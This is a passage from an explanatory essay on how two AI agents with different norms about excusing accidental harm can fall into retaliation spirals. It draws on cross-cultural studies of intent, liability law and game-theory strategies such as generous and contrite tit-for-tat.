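# When agents disagree about whether accidental harm should be excused

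## What is an accident, and how can two agents disagree about excusing one?

People often harm each other by accident, and communities have different rules about what should follow. Some forgive a harm that nobody intended, some require payment for it, and some have allowed the injured side to strike back. When two parties live by different rules, each can believe that the other did wrong in the same accident. The same could happen between AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks for an owner with little supervision.

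Suppose two companies share a depot. One runs a delivery agent, the courier, which drives pallets in and out. The other runs a stock agent, the storekeeper, which looks after forty crates of glassware. One morning the courier's vehicle hits the crates and breaks all the glassware. An accident is a harm that the agent who caused it did not intend, whether it came from a slip, a false belief or carelessness, or was an unforeseen side effect. The courier did not intend to break the glassware, so this is an accident.

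Each agent has an excuse norm, a rule for what response an accidental harm permits or requires. The courier is an excusing agent. Its norm forbids retaliation for a harm known to be accidental, and it expects others to excuse its own accidents in the same way. The storekeeper is a strict agent, whose norm calls for retaliation or payment after any harm, intended or not. The storekeeper sends a bill, the courier refuses to pay, and the storekeeper keeps a pallet of the courier's goods worth about as much as the glass. This settles the debt under the storekeeper's norm, but under the courier's norm the storekeeper has deliberately taken goods in response to an accident, and even an excusing agent may respond to a deliberate taking. If the courier does respond, the two may enter a retaliation spiral, a sequence in which each side treats the other's last reply as a new offence.

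In law, strict liability is responsibility for a harm regardless of intent or care, which is roughly what the storekeeper's norm imposes. Negligence is failure to take the care that a stated standard requires. Under a negligence rule, the courier would pay only if, say, it had driven faster than the depot allows. Such standards often depend on foreseeability, which is whether an agent could have been expected to anticipate the harm.

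The remaining terms describe possible ways to resolve the disagreement. A norm-adaptive agent can follow different norms with different agents, so a norm-adaptive courier might pay the storekeeper but still forgive other excusing agents and expect forgiveness from them. A tamper-evident log is a record that lets a reader detect whether anything was later changed or deleted. A no-fault payment compensates the injured side without an admission of wrongdoing. An accident procedure is a set of agreed steps for reporting, judging and settling an accidental harm, and the two companies could have written one before they moved in together.

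### Four kinds of accident

The courier could have broken the glass in several ways, and a norm may excuse one but not another. In a slip, the courier has a sound plan but fails to carry it out. For example, it brakes in time, but its wheels slide on a wet patch. The courier could also carry out its plan perfectly but act on a false belief. For example, it crushes the crates because its inventory wrongly lists them as empty packaging for disposal.

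In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin illustrated the difference with a story about two donkeys, retold in The Spectator's *The philosophical puzzles of the British Socrates*. A man decides to shoot his own donkey, which grazes in a field with his neighbour's. In one version, he mistakes the neighbour's donkey for his own and shoots it. In the other, he aims at his own donkey, but it steps aside as he fires and he hits the neighbour's. The neighbour loses a donkey in both versions, and the puzzle is how the man should word his apology in each.

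An accident can also be an unforeseen side effect, with no bungled movement and no mistake about the crates. The courier parks a heavy truck beside the storeroom, as it meant to, and the vibration shakes the glass off the shelf. A side effect that the agent foresaw is not an accident in this sense. *Moral status of accidents* (Saxe, 2016) discusses a man called Ethan who sees a fire start in a market and punches somebody who is blocking his way to it. Ethan did not want to hurt anyone for its own sake, but he knew he was hurting the man, so his punch was not an accident. People do not always draw the line this way. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) summarises Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiments, in which participants judged environmentally harmful side effects intentional and helpful ones unintentional.

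Carelessness is more a judgment about how the harm came about than a separate mechanism. The courier was careless if its wheels slid after it skipped its brake check, or if it relied on a wrong inventory when it could have opened a crate. Recklessness, where the agent knows of a danger and takes the risk anyway, comes closest to intent without reaching it. According to Kupfer and colleagues, Anglo-American criminal law punishes intentional wrongdoing more than recklessness and recklessness more than negligence, and usually does not punish a blameless accident.

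### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose first that the storekeeper does not believe the courier, because the crates stood where the courier wanted to park and ramming them was one way to clear the space. This is a factual disagreement about whether the harm was accidental. Evidence such as braking data, camera footage, or the inventory file could resolve it.

Evidence that a harm was accidental does not always reduce people's blame as much as it should. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Monroe and Malle in which strong political partisans in the United States learned that a violation was accidental, or that the wrongdoer had a good reason for it. This reduced their blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. Kupfer and colleagues also report Kneer and Machery's finding that observers infer more carelessness from a severe harm than from a minor one. Still, the two sides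 in such a dispute disagree about the wrongdoer's state of mind, which a good enough record would settle.

Even after reading the complete log and accepting that the wheels slid and the courier meant no harm, the storekeeper may refuse to cancel the bill. Any remaining dispute is a normative disagreement, which is a dispute over what should follow, given agreed facts. Here, the agents disagree about whether intent matters at all. Neither has misunderstood anything, and a strict norm can have reasons behind it, such as deterrence. Communities that normally excuse accidents also make exceptions. Barrett and Saxe (2021) note in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that American law has always held the owner of a wild animal responsible for the damage it does.

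Two agents may also agree that intent matters and that blameless accidents deserve forgiveness, but disagree about which accidents are blameless. One experiment asked people in several small-scale societies about a man who poisoned the village well by mistake, and many judged him about as harshly as a deliberate poisoner. In Scientific American's *But Did They Do It on Purpose?*, the anthropologist Clark Barrett, who led the research, explained that the respondents accepted the poisoning was accidental but held that "it's your responsibility to be vigilant" where so much harm is possible. Barrett and Saxe add that people who depend on scarce water may regard putting anything into a shared well as dangerous in itself.

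An observer would find this hard to tell apart from a strict norm. But someone who reasons this way might readily excuse a mistake they thought reasonable, and changing their mind would mean persuading them about wells rather than about intentions. Members of the same society also disagree about how much care is enough. Barrett and Saxe note that American courts have reached opposite conclusions about negligence in comparable cases where an uncommon precaution would have prevented the accident. Disagreements between AI agents raise the further problem of whose ability to foresee harm should set the standard.

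The remaining questions are what the remedy should be (nothing, an apology, payment or retaliation) and who owes it. An accident can call for a smaller remedy than deliberate harm but still require one. Barrett and Saxe describe Malagasy adults who expect an apology and restitution when somebody accidentally breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken, but a village assembly and punitive damages when the person did it deliberately. Americans with no legal training likewise think that the victim should be compensated whether or not anyone intended the harm.

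This matters for the depot because the two norms there are closer than they first seem. The courier's norm rules out retaliation but doesn't cover payment, and the storekeeper's norm allows payment in place of retaliation, so both agents could accept payment if they agree on who pays: the courier out of its own budget, the company that runs it, the firm that built it, or an insurer. People's intuitions about who should pay vary with the setting. In one experiment that Barrett and Saxe cite, American college students assigned more liability for a truck hitting a cyclist when the truck was out on business.

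So better information can end a factual disagreement, but it may not end the others. It can narrow a dispute over care, since a log records how fast the courier was going and what its sensors picked up, but not how fast it should have been going. Information might even make things worse, because while the facts are in doubt, each side can put the other's behaviour down to ignorance. Once they agree on the facts, ignorance no longer explains why the courier won't pay for what it broke, or why the storekeeper took the pallet in response to an accident.

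### Do human norms differ?

Societies differ in how readily they excuse accidents, although how much they differ is disputed. The main experiment, which used a case about a poisoned well, is reported in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016). It covered 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Karo Batak of Sumatra, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in rural Ukraine.

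Each participant heard four short stories, which drew on four kinds of wrong: taking another person's bag, striking someone, poisoning a well and eating a forbidden food. In one story the character acted deliberately. In another he acted by accident, for instance by tripping into the person he struck or mistaking the bag for his own. The other two stories didn't mention intention, but one gave him a motive for the act and the other a motive against it. Participants then rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward it deserved, and what others would think of him. The researchers pooled the deliberate and motivated acts as "high intent" and the rest as "low intent". Half of the low-intent stories therefore never described the act as an accident, which makes the comparison a less precise test of excuse norms than it first appears.

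Across the whole sample, high intent multiplied the odds of a judgement one step harsher by about 5. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for the poisoned well and only 1.5 for the forbidden food, which fell just short of statistical significance. Barrett and colleagues gave odds only for the pooled sample, but their charts for each society show that intent had its largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. According to Saxe, people there thought it very bad to take the bag deliberately and not bad to take it by mistake. Intent had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. Himba respondents rated the accidental taking almost as bad as the deliberate one, and Yasawa was the only society in which intent made no detectable difference in any of the four stories. With roughly thirty people per society, the study could have missed a small effect in either place.

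In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" match closely enough across languages to compare the scores. He noted that the Yasawans gave everything, even poisoning, the same mild rating, and may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. He also pointed out that the theft story was about strangers, although nearly everybody on the island knows everybody else.

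Barrett replied that experienced ethnographers had helped design and translate the stories at every site, and that ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together, as one would expect of moral judgements. He conceded that some or all of the variation might come from how people understood the scenarios, but defended the study as a baseline for others to explain. Sperber answered that the data were compatible with real differences in moral judgement but gave them little support.

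Sperber is persuasive about the fine numerical comparison but less so about Yasawa. Saxe reports that the islanders had no trouble saying which acts were accidental when asked directly. In a second set of stories, all about one man hitting another, they judged the blow far less severely if the man struck in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. This counts against the idea that they pointed to the middle by habit. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues cite a replication in which indigenous Fijians again weighed outcomes above intentions, though not in every situation.

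Saxe suggests instead that Yasawans' public answers may differ from what they privately think, because they have a norm against speculating about other people's thoughts. That is a serious complication for a psychologist, but it matters less here because what a community will publicly demand after an accident is close to what an excuse norm is.

In the second set of stories, virtually all the societies treated self-defence and necessity as strongly mitigating. They disagreed about a man who struck someone because he wrongly believed he was breaking up a fight. His mistake counted heavily in his favour in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not at all on Yasawa. In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin (1961) separated a justification, which denies that the act was wrong, from an excuse, which denies that the agent was responsible for it. By this distinction, the ten societies nearly agreed about justifications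 but disagreed about excuses.

Five years later Barrett himself warned against dividing societies into those that care about intentions and those that do not. Barrett and Saxe re-examined the data and found that judgements depended more on the kind of wrong, and on how each society regarded it, than on any general tendency to weigh or ignore intent. The same caution applies to the labels "strict agent" and "excusing agent". An agent may be excusing about broken glass and strict about a contaminated water supply, so two agents could agree on a dozen accidents before they met one that their norms treat differently.

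All of this evidence bears only indirectly on the mismatch between courier and storekeeper, because respondents judged a character in a story and did not have to deal with a real counterpart who held the opposite rule. The closest case was a story about a man who hit a weak person to toughen him up, sincerely believing this was praiseworthy although his community did not. He acted deliberately, so this was not an accident, but Barrett and colleagues found no society, including Los Angeles, in which people judged him more leniently because of his different moral belief.

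## Why would an agent punish a harm it knows was accidental?

A strict norm can look pointless, because punishing an accident doesn't undo it. To make this objection precise, suppose that every day the courier hauls the storekeeper's empty crates to the yard and the storekeeper wraps the courier's pallets. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so each agent gains 2 on a day when both help. An agent that withholds its help is better off by 1, and its partner is worse off by 3.

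One day the courier's battery fails and it can't move the crates, so the storekeeper loses 3. If the storekeeper retaliates by leaving the pallets unwrapped, the courier loses 3 and the storekeeper saves 1, which leaves them 2 worse off in total. If the courier could not have prevented the failure, the punishment also corrects no behaviour. This is the main reason for excusing accidents. It is a much stronger reason against retaliation than against compensation, because a payment of 3 would shift the loss to the courier without adding to it.

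Retaliation that never ends does much more damage than limited retaliation. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) reports simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. The players had repeated chances to revise their actions, with a 2% risk of a mistake each time. Their payoffs stayed fairly stable however long the game lasted when they used limited retaliation, but fell sharply in longer games when they used a grim trigger, a strategy that never forgives. Both players used the same plan in each simulation, so neither faced a partner with a different norm. Even the successful plan involved some retaliation, so the result supports forgiving a mistake eventually but doesn't show that an agent should excuse it at once.

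### Faked accidents

An agent that excuses every accident gives its partners a reason to fake them. The courier could leave the crates where they are, save itself 1, and blame the battery. If the storekeeper can't check, it can't tell a faked failure from a real one.

Let q be the share of unverifiable accident claims that the storekeeper excuses. It answers the rest with one retaliation, which costs the courier 3. A courier that fakes an accident therefore gains 1 and expects to lose 3(1 − q), and the threat deters it only when

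3(1 − q) ≥ 1, or q ≤ 2/3.

If the storekeeper excused nine claims in ten, a faker would gain 1 and expect to lose only 0.3. To deter faking, the storekeeper has to punish at least a third of the claims it cannot check, and some or all of those claims will be honest.

This supports some strictness, but less than the storekeeper's norm requires. Each punished accident destroys 2, so the pair loses an extra two thirds per honest accident on average when q is two thirds, and an extra 2 when the storekeeper retaliates every time. Harsher punishment doesn't reduce this average loss. If the storekeeper withheld its help for two days instead of one, it could excuse five claims in six, but each punishment would destroy 4, so the average would again be two thirds. Game theorists have studied a similar compromise called generous tit-for-tat. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that this strategy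 cooperates with some probability even after the partner has failed to cooperate.

The calculation treats each claim on its own. In practice, a courier that blamed its battery every morning would soon reveal that it was lying, and the storekeeper could excuse a first claim more readily than a fifth. If the storekeeper also had a check that exposed one in three faked claims, it could excuse every claim that passed.

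### Punishment when nobody cheated

The threat of punishment may work so well that the courier never fakes an accident. Every claim that reaches the storekeeper is then honest, and the storekeeper can work this out. But if it excuses them all, faking becomes profitable again. To keep the courier honest, it must keep punishing some accidents it has good reason to believe are real.

Economists found the same pattern in a model of price-fixing. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm would earn more by secretly producing extra. The firms can see only the market price, not each other's output, and a low price could mean either that somebody cheated or that demand was weak.

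The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel. Everyone's profits are low during that period. A firm that overproduces makes more money today but is more likely to set off a price war. If the trigger price and the length of the punishment are right, the added risk exactly offsets the gain and no firm cheats.

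Demand still drops from time to time, causing price wars. Each firm knows the others' costs and incentives, so it can tell that none of them had a reason to cheat. They start the price war anyway, because a single firm would lose by holding back output while the others compete, and if they all agreed to ignore low prices, cheating would become profitable again. In an example from Green and Porter, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of all weeks in one, without any cheating. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s, although Green and Porter claim only that the railways may have behaved as the model predicts.

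Green and Porter also note that a cartel can do better by giving up some profit in normal times, which makes cheating less tempting and allows fewer or shorter punishments. Similarly, if a depot agent gained only 0.5 by withholding help, the storekeeper could excuse five unverifiable claims in six.

The model explains why anyone would knowingly punish a blameless party, but its firms all follow the same rule. They expect the price war, know when it will end, and have no reason to take it as an insult. The courier never agreed to such a rule, so it could easily see the storekeeper's retaliation as an attack.

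### Making the injurer pay

Liability also affects how carefully agents behave. The legal economist Steven Shavell has worked out when strict liability is better than negligence at making them careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out his basic model, in which an injurer spends x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as care increases, and causes harm h. The best level of care, x*, minimises the total cost, x + p(x)h.

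Under strict liability the injurer pays for its care and for any harm, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h and it chooses x*. Under negligence, suppose a court sets x* as the required standard. An injurer that meets the standard pays only x*, while one that falls short must also pay for the harm it causes, so the injurer again chooses x*. Both rules lead to the same level of care, so the general claim that liability makes agents careful is no reason to prefer the storekeeper's norm to a negligence rule.

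*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that the difference between the two rules is in how often the injurer takes the risk at all. Suppose careful driving costs the courier $2 a trip, and even a careful trip has a one in a thousand chance of breaking $5,000 worth of glass. The expected damage is $5, so the full cost of the trip is $7. If the trip is worth only $4 to the courier, it should not make the trip. It will make the trip anyway under negligence, because it has met the standard of care and pays only the $2, but not under strict liability, where it also expects to pay the $5.

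Strict liability is also easier for a judge to apply, because the judge needs to know only how much harm was done. Under negligence the judge must also work out how much care was appropriate and how much the injurer took. Some precautions are almost impossible to observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A court cannot include these in its standard, but a driver who pays for every accident has a reason to take them.

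These advantages are clearest when only the injurer can affect the risk. If the storekeeper knows that the courier will pay for any broken glass, it has no reason to keep its crates out of the driving lane. The usual remedy is to refuse compensation to careless victims, but a careful victim may still expose itself to danger too often. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, since each would have to bear the whole loss. In his example of drivers and pedestrians, strict liability is better when it matters more to reduce driving, and negligence is better when it matters more to reduce walking.

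American courts mostly use negligence and reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as work with explosives. They also generally require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this requirement is a mistake, because a common activity can be just as dangerous. Even without it, a courier driving slowly around a depot might not be dangerous enough for strict liability to apply.

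Shavell's ranking gives less support to excusing every accident without asking for payment. When only the injurer can affect the risk, he ranks strict liability first, negligence second and no liability last, because an injurer that never pays has no financial reason to be careful. An excusing agent could avoid much of this problem by excusing only accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented.

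Somebody also has to bear the loss. If the storekeeper excuses the courier, it still has forty crates of broken glass. It could fairly argue that the courier chose to make the trip and profited from it, so the courier should pay even if neither did anything wrong. That argument has less force if the storekeeper can insure its stock cheaply. Shavell's 2005 survey treats liability as a kind of insurance for victims, but one that puts risk on injurers and requires lawyers and courts. His 1980 comparison left out both the risk and the legal costs.

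The argument for strict liability supports payment enforced by a court that both sides must obey. Retaliation at the depot takes 3 from the courier, equal to the harm the courier did, so it gives the courier the same incentive as a payment of 3. But the storekeeper recovers only 1, and the other 2 are lost.

### Strict liability around the world

Strict norms are common enough in the anthropological record that they are unlikely to be a simple mistake. Curtin and colleagues searched 4,706 paragraphs from ethnographies of 146 societies for evidence of strict liability. Two people rated each society independently. Only 38 societies had enough evidence to rate. Strict liability was clearly present in 16, absent in 12, and intermediate or unclear in 10. The 16 came from several regions and included hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers.

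Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, even a wholly accidental killing obliged the dead person's clan to take revenge. The Suku of Central Africa required a payment of two slaves for any killing, deliberate or not. The Eastern Toraja of Indonesia were an intermediate case. One Toraja man cut his companion's leg in the night, mistaking it for an eel, and paid two buffaloes after the companion bled to death.

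Three quarters of the strict cases involved a death, so the survey provides less evidence about how these societies treated broken property. The ethnographers also had not set out to study the question, and some societies with strict rules still considered intentions at times.

Curtin and colleagues suspected that strict liability is more common in societies with intensive kinship, where extended families, clans and cousin marriage tie people closely together. In the ethnographic sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in kinship intensity was associated with 40% higher odds of strict liability. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.66 to 3.2, so these data cannot show whether the link exists.

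The researchers found stronger evidence when they returned to the story experiment by Barrett and colleagues in ten societies. An ethnographer from each site described local kinship without knowing the hypothesis, and three coders used the answers to score its intensity. The more intensive a society's kinship, the smaller the gap between its judgements of high-intent and low-intent harms. For each additional standard deviation of kinship intensity, the gap shrank by 0.30 standard deviations of the severity score (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39). The effect was largest for theft, smaller for hitting and poisoning, and not statistically significant for the forbidden food.

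People in societies with more intensive kinship tended to judge low-intent hitting more harshly, but they judged high-intent hitting about as harshly as people in other societies did. But the Sursurunga, who had some of the most intensive kinship in the sample, still judged high-intent and low-intent acts 0.85 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.08 on Yasawa. The study covered only ten societies and could not vary kinship experimentally, so it cannot establish that intensive kinship makes people stricter.

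Curtin and colleagues offer several possible explanations. One is that working out what somebody intended takes effort, which is more worthwhile when people choose their partners freely than when family ties already make behaviour predictable. Another is that ignoring intent may help keep the peace between clans. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. His own clan is sure it was an accident, the victim's clan is sure it was murder, and everybody in the area is allied to one side or the other, so nobody can judge impartially. If both clans accept that a death requires a fixed payment whatever the killer meant, they don't need to agree on what he intended.

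This is a good reason for strictness between groups that cannot trust each other's account of events, but only if both expect the same rule. Where strict liability is the custom, a person who pleads that he meant no harm is breaking a norm. The courier makes that plea and expects it to settle the matter, so applying the storekeeper's rule starts a quarrel that a shared rule would have prevented.

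## How does one accident lead to repeated retaliation?

A small model, made for this reference and not taken from published research, illustrates when such a quarrel starts and how long it can last. Two agents help each other every day, at the same cost of 1 and benefit of 3 as before, and retaliate by withholding help for a day. One agent causes harm that both know was accidental. After that, each judges every act by its own norm. Both norms permit retaliation for deliberate, unjustified harm, and under both, justified retaliation is not an offence.

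### The four pairings

If both agents are excusing, the injured one does not retaliate and they keep helping each other. If both are strict, the injured agent withholds its help once. The offender accepts the loss because its own norm requires this retaliation. It helps again the next day, and neither agent retaliates further.

Now suppose a strict agent harms an excusing one. The storekeeper's wrapping machine jams and the courier's pallets go out unwrapped. The storekeeper would have accepted retaliation, but the courier excuses the accident and doesn't retaliate, so the storekeeper has no reason to start a quarrel.

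Repeated retaliation starts only when an agent that excuses accidents harms one that doesn't. On Monday the courier, which excuses accidents, can't move the crates because its battery fails. The storekeeper, which doesn't excuse them, withholds its help on Tuesday, as its norm requires, and considers the matter settled. The courier expected to be excused, so it withholds its own help on Wednesday, and the storekeeper counts this as a new offence.

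| Day | Event | Under the courier's norm | Under the storekeeper's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The courier's battery fails | Excused accident | Offence |
| Tuesday | The storekeeper withholds help | Offence | Justified reply |
| Wednesday | The courier withholds help | Justified reply | Offence |
| Thursday | The storekeeper withholds help | Offence | Justified reply |

The agents agree on all the facts, follow their own norms exactly and make no further mistakes. They disagree directly only about whether to excuse Monday's accident, but this leads them to opposite judgements of every later day, and neither norm contains anything that would end the retaliation.

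A spiral starts only when an excusing agent accidentally harms a strict one, so if both agents in a mixed pair cause accidents equally often, half of their accidents start a spiral. In a large population where agents meet at random and a share s of them is strict, an accident starts a spiral with probability s(1 − s). This is 9% when a tenth of the agents are strict and peaks at 25% when half are. It falls to zero when all of them are strict, so strictness leads to spirals only when the norms are mixed.

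### How long a spiral lasts

Real agents sometimes let things go. Suppose that each side lets a harm pass without a reply with probability g, and that this applies to the original accident too. A spiral reaches n retaliations only if the agents fail to let it go n times in a row, which has probability (1 − g)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of retaliations:

(1 − g) + (1 − g)² + (1 − g)³ + … = (1 − g)/g.

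The expected number of retaliations is 9 when g is 0.1 and 2 when g is 1/3. Each retaliation causes a loss of 2, so raising g from 0.1 to 1/3 reduces the expected loss from 18 to 4.

Forgiveness by one side reduces retaliation even if the other side never forgives. If the storekeeper always retaliates and the courier forgives a third of the time, the expected total is 5 retaliations. If the courier always forgives, the storekeeper retaliates exactly once.

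So far every reply has been equally harsh. Suppose instead that the first retaliation does harm h and each later one is k times as harsh as the one before. The expected total harm from retaliation is then

h(1 − g) / (1 − k(1 − g)),

which is finite only when k(1 − g) is below 1. With g at 1/3, the total is 2h if the replies stay the same size and 10h if each is 40% harsher than the last. At 50% harsher it has no finite value. The expected number of retaliations is still only 2, and a third of accidents lead to none at all. The average is so high because a few spirals run on for a long time and become extremely harsh. Real agents would eventually run out of ways to hurt each other, so the infinite total means that only their capacity for harm sets a limit.

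Retaliation that shrinks with each reply can limit the total harm. If each reply does half as much harm as the act before it, the total can't exceed twice the harm of the original accident, even if both sides always retaliate.

### Tit-for-tat and noise

Game theorists have studied similar spirals in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly between players who follow the same rule. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for this game, but it can't correct mistakes (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?*).

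If one of two tit-for-tat players withholds help by mistake, the other copies it the next day, the first copies that the day after, and they go on taking turns withholding help. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) shows that if players occasionally make such errors, in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, as if both players were tossing coins. At the depot, each agent would earn an average of 1 a day instead of 2.

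Two tit-for-tat players can fall into repeated retaliation even though they follow the same rule. Tit-for-tat treats an unprovoked refusal and a reply to one in the same way, so the first reply prompts another. The two strict agents in the model avoid this because the offender recognises that the retaliation was due.

The grim trigger, which never forgives, does even worse. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, reports that it came seventh of 14 entries in the first tournament and 52nd in the second, where it was last among the 39 entries that never defected first. A threat of endless punishment should be a strong deterrent, but the program had no way to announce it, and its partners found out too late to adjust. The storekeeper's norm has the same weakness if the courier learns of it only after the accident.

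Generous tit-for-tat recovers from an accidental defection because it sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. If two players use this strategy and each forgives a defection with probability g, one accidental defection leads to an average of (1 − g)/g retaliations before both cooperate again, assuming no further errors.

The Axelrod *Overview of strategies*, which documents a software library for running these games, gives the usual forgiveness probability as

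g = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)).

Here R is the payoff when both players cooperate and P is the payoff when neither does. When only one cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. With the standard values of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, g is 1/3. At the depot T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1, so g is 2/3. This matches the two thirds of unverifiable claims that the storekeeper could excuse before faking became worthwhile. When g is 2/3, an accident leads to half a retaliation on average.

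### Contrition and standing

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keeps track of who is in the wrong. Each player is in either good or bad standing. A player that cooperates is in good standing afterwards. A player that defects is in bad standing afterwards, unless it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. A contrite player cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

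Suppose both depot agents follow this rule and the courier fails to help by mistake, losing its good standing. The next day the courier helps, while the storekeeper withholds help and stays in good standing. By the end of that day both are in good standing again, and they both help from then on. This is the model's strict pair, in which the offender accepts a single retaliation.

The rule can also be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can spread in a population where everyone else uses it. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that a modified tit-for-tat can be stable when mistakes are always possible, although no strategy with fixed responses is stable when they aren't. Mistakes matter because they eventually lead players into every possible situation, so a strategy that responds badly in any of them does worse.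 Constant defection is also stable when mistakes are possible, so stability doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Boerlijst and colleagues then simulated evolution. They began with populations that never cooperated, let strategies with higher scores spread, and introduced random new ones. About one move in a thousand went wrong. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of 100 runs when the temptation to defect was high and in 71 of 100 when it was low.

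These simulations included only errors in carrying out a move. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite players can't recover when one misperceives the other's move. Suppose the courier helps, but the storekeeper wrongly believes that it didn't. The storekeeper thinks it was provoked and withholds its help. The courier sees this as unprovoked, so it withholds its own help the next day. The storekeeper thinks its first refusal had settled the matter, so it retaliates again. The two continue taking turns indefinitely, and each believes it is in good standing.

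The table for the courier and the storekeeper shows the same pattern from Tuesday onwards. The cause is different, because a misperception is a disagreement about the facts, but here both agents know what happened. Under its own norm, the courier is still in good standing after an accident, so it has nothing to be contrite about. Unlike generosity, contrition requires the agents to agree about who is at fault.

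*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares the two remedies using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective with players that hadn't adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster once the others had adapted. The players did not have mismatched norms about excusing accidents, but the result suggests that generosity is the safer choice for an agent that doesn't yet know its partner's rule.

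A recent test is consistent with this advice. The blog post *A new preprint* (2025) describes a very large tournament in which the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Most of the strategies ahead of it had learned by trial and error. The post's advice for players who want to cooperate successfully includes being generous in noisy settings.

### Players with different rules

Some of the published results pair players with different rules. Boerlijst and colleagues studied a strategy called Remorse, which uses the same definition of standing as contrite tit-for-tat and cooperates only if it was in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the previous round. Two Remorse players recover from a slip within a few rounds, as two contrite players do.

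But a Remorse player and a contrite player don't recover reliably when they meet. Suppose the Remorse player defects by mistake. In the next round it cooperates, which restores its good standing, while the contrite player retaliates. The Remorse player then defects because they didn't both cooperate in the previous round. The contrite player treats this as a new offence and retaliates again, and the exchange continues until another mistake happens to break it. Even if mistakes are very rare, both players cooperate in only three sevenths of all rounds. With the depot's payoffs, each would earn about 1.4 a day, compared with almost 2 if it played with its own kind.

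The same thing happens with Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake, whether a slip or a misperception. But a Pavlov player and a contrite player both cooperate in only a third of rounds, which would give each depot agent about 1.1 a day. Pavlov does cooperate well with Remorse, because the two strategies behave identically as long as both players are in good standing. Two agents can therefore avoid a spiral with different rules, as long as those rules end a quarrel at the same time.

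These pairings are the closest published results to the case of the courier and the storekeeper. They support the claim that two rules can each work well among players who share them, but produce a long conflict when a player following one meets a player following the other. However, none of these strategies depends on intent. The contrite player and the Remorse player agree that the slip was an offence and differ only in how they respond to it, whereas the courier denies that there was one.

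### What observers add

In a larger community, an agent often meets partners it has never dealt with and has to rely on their reputations. Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which agents help those with a good reputation and earn a good reputation themselves by helping. An accident can then affect agents who had no part in it.

The simplest rule for judging reputation counts any help as good and any refusal as bad. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) explain in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* how one accident makes cooperation collapse under this rule. An agent that accidentally fails to help gets a bad reputation, so a second agent refuses to help it. That refusal gives the second agent a bad reputation, so a third agent refuses to help the second, and so on.

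The leading eight, a set of norms that make finer distinctions, can prevent this when everyone agrees on each agent's reputation. Under all eight, a good agent can refuse to help a bad one without losing its reputation, and a bad agent can regain its reputation by helping a good one. But an agent that fails to help a good partner gets a bad reputation whatever the reason, so none of the eight excuses accidents. On this point they are closer to the storekeeper's norm than to the courier's.

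Agents that judge privately can disagree about who is good. Suppose a cleaning agent also works at the depot, and all three agents begin with good reputations. The courier helps the storekeeper, but the cleaner misjudges this and marks the courier as bad. The cleaner later refuses to help the courier, believing this is justified. The courier and the storekeeper still consider the courier good, so they mark the cleaner as bad. One error has led to two more disagreements, even though all three agents follow the same norm.

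An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), works out which norms survive such errors. In each round, one agent can accept a loss to give another a larger benefit. Everyone watches and privately judges the agent who made the choice, and each judgement has a small chance of being reversed. The paper compares 16 norms under which a judgement depends only on what the agent did and whether the observer thinks the recipient is good.

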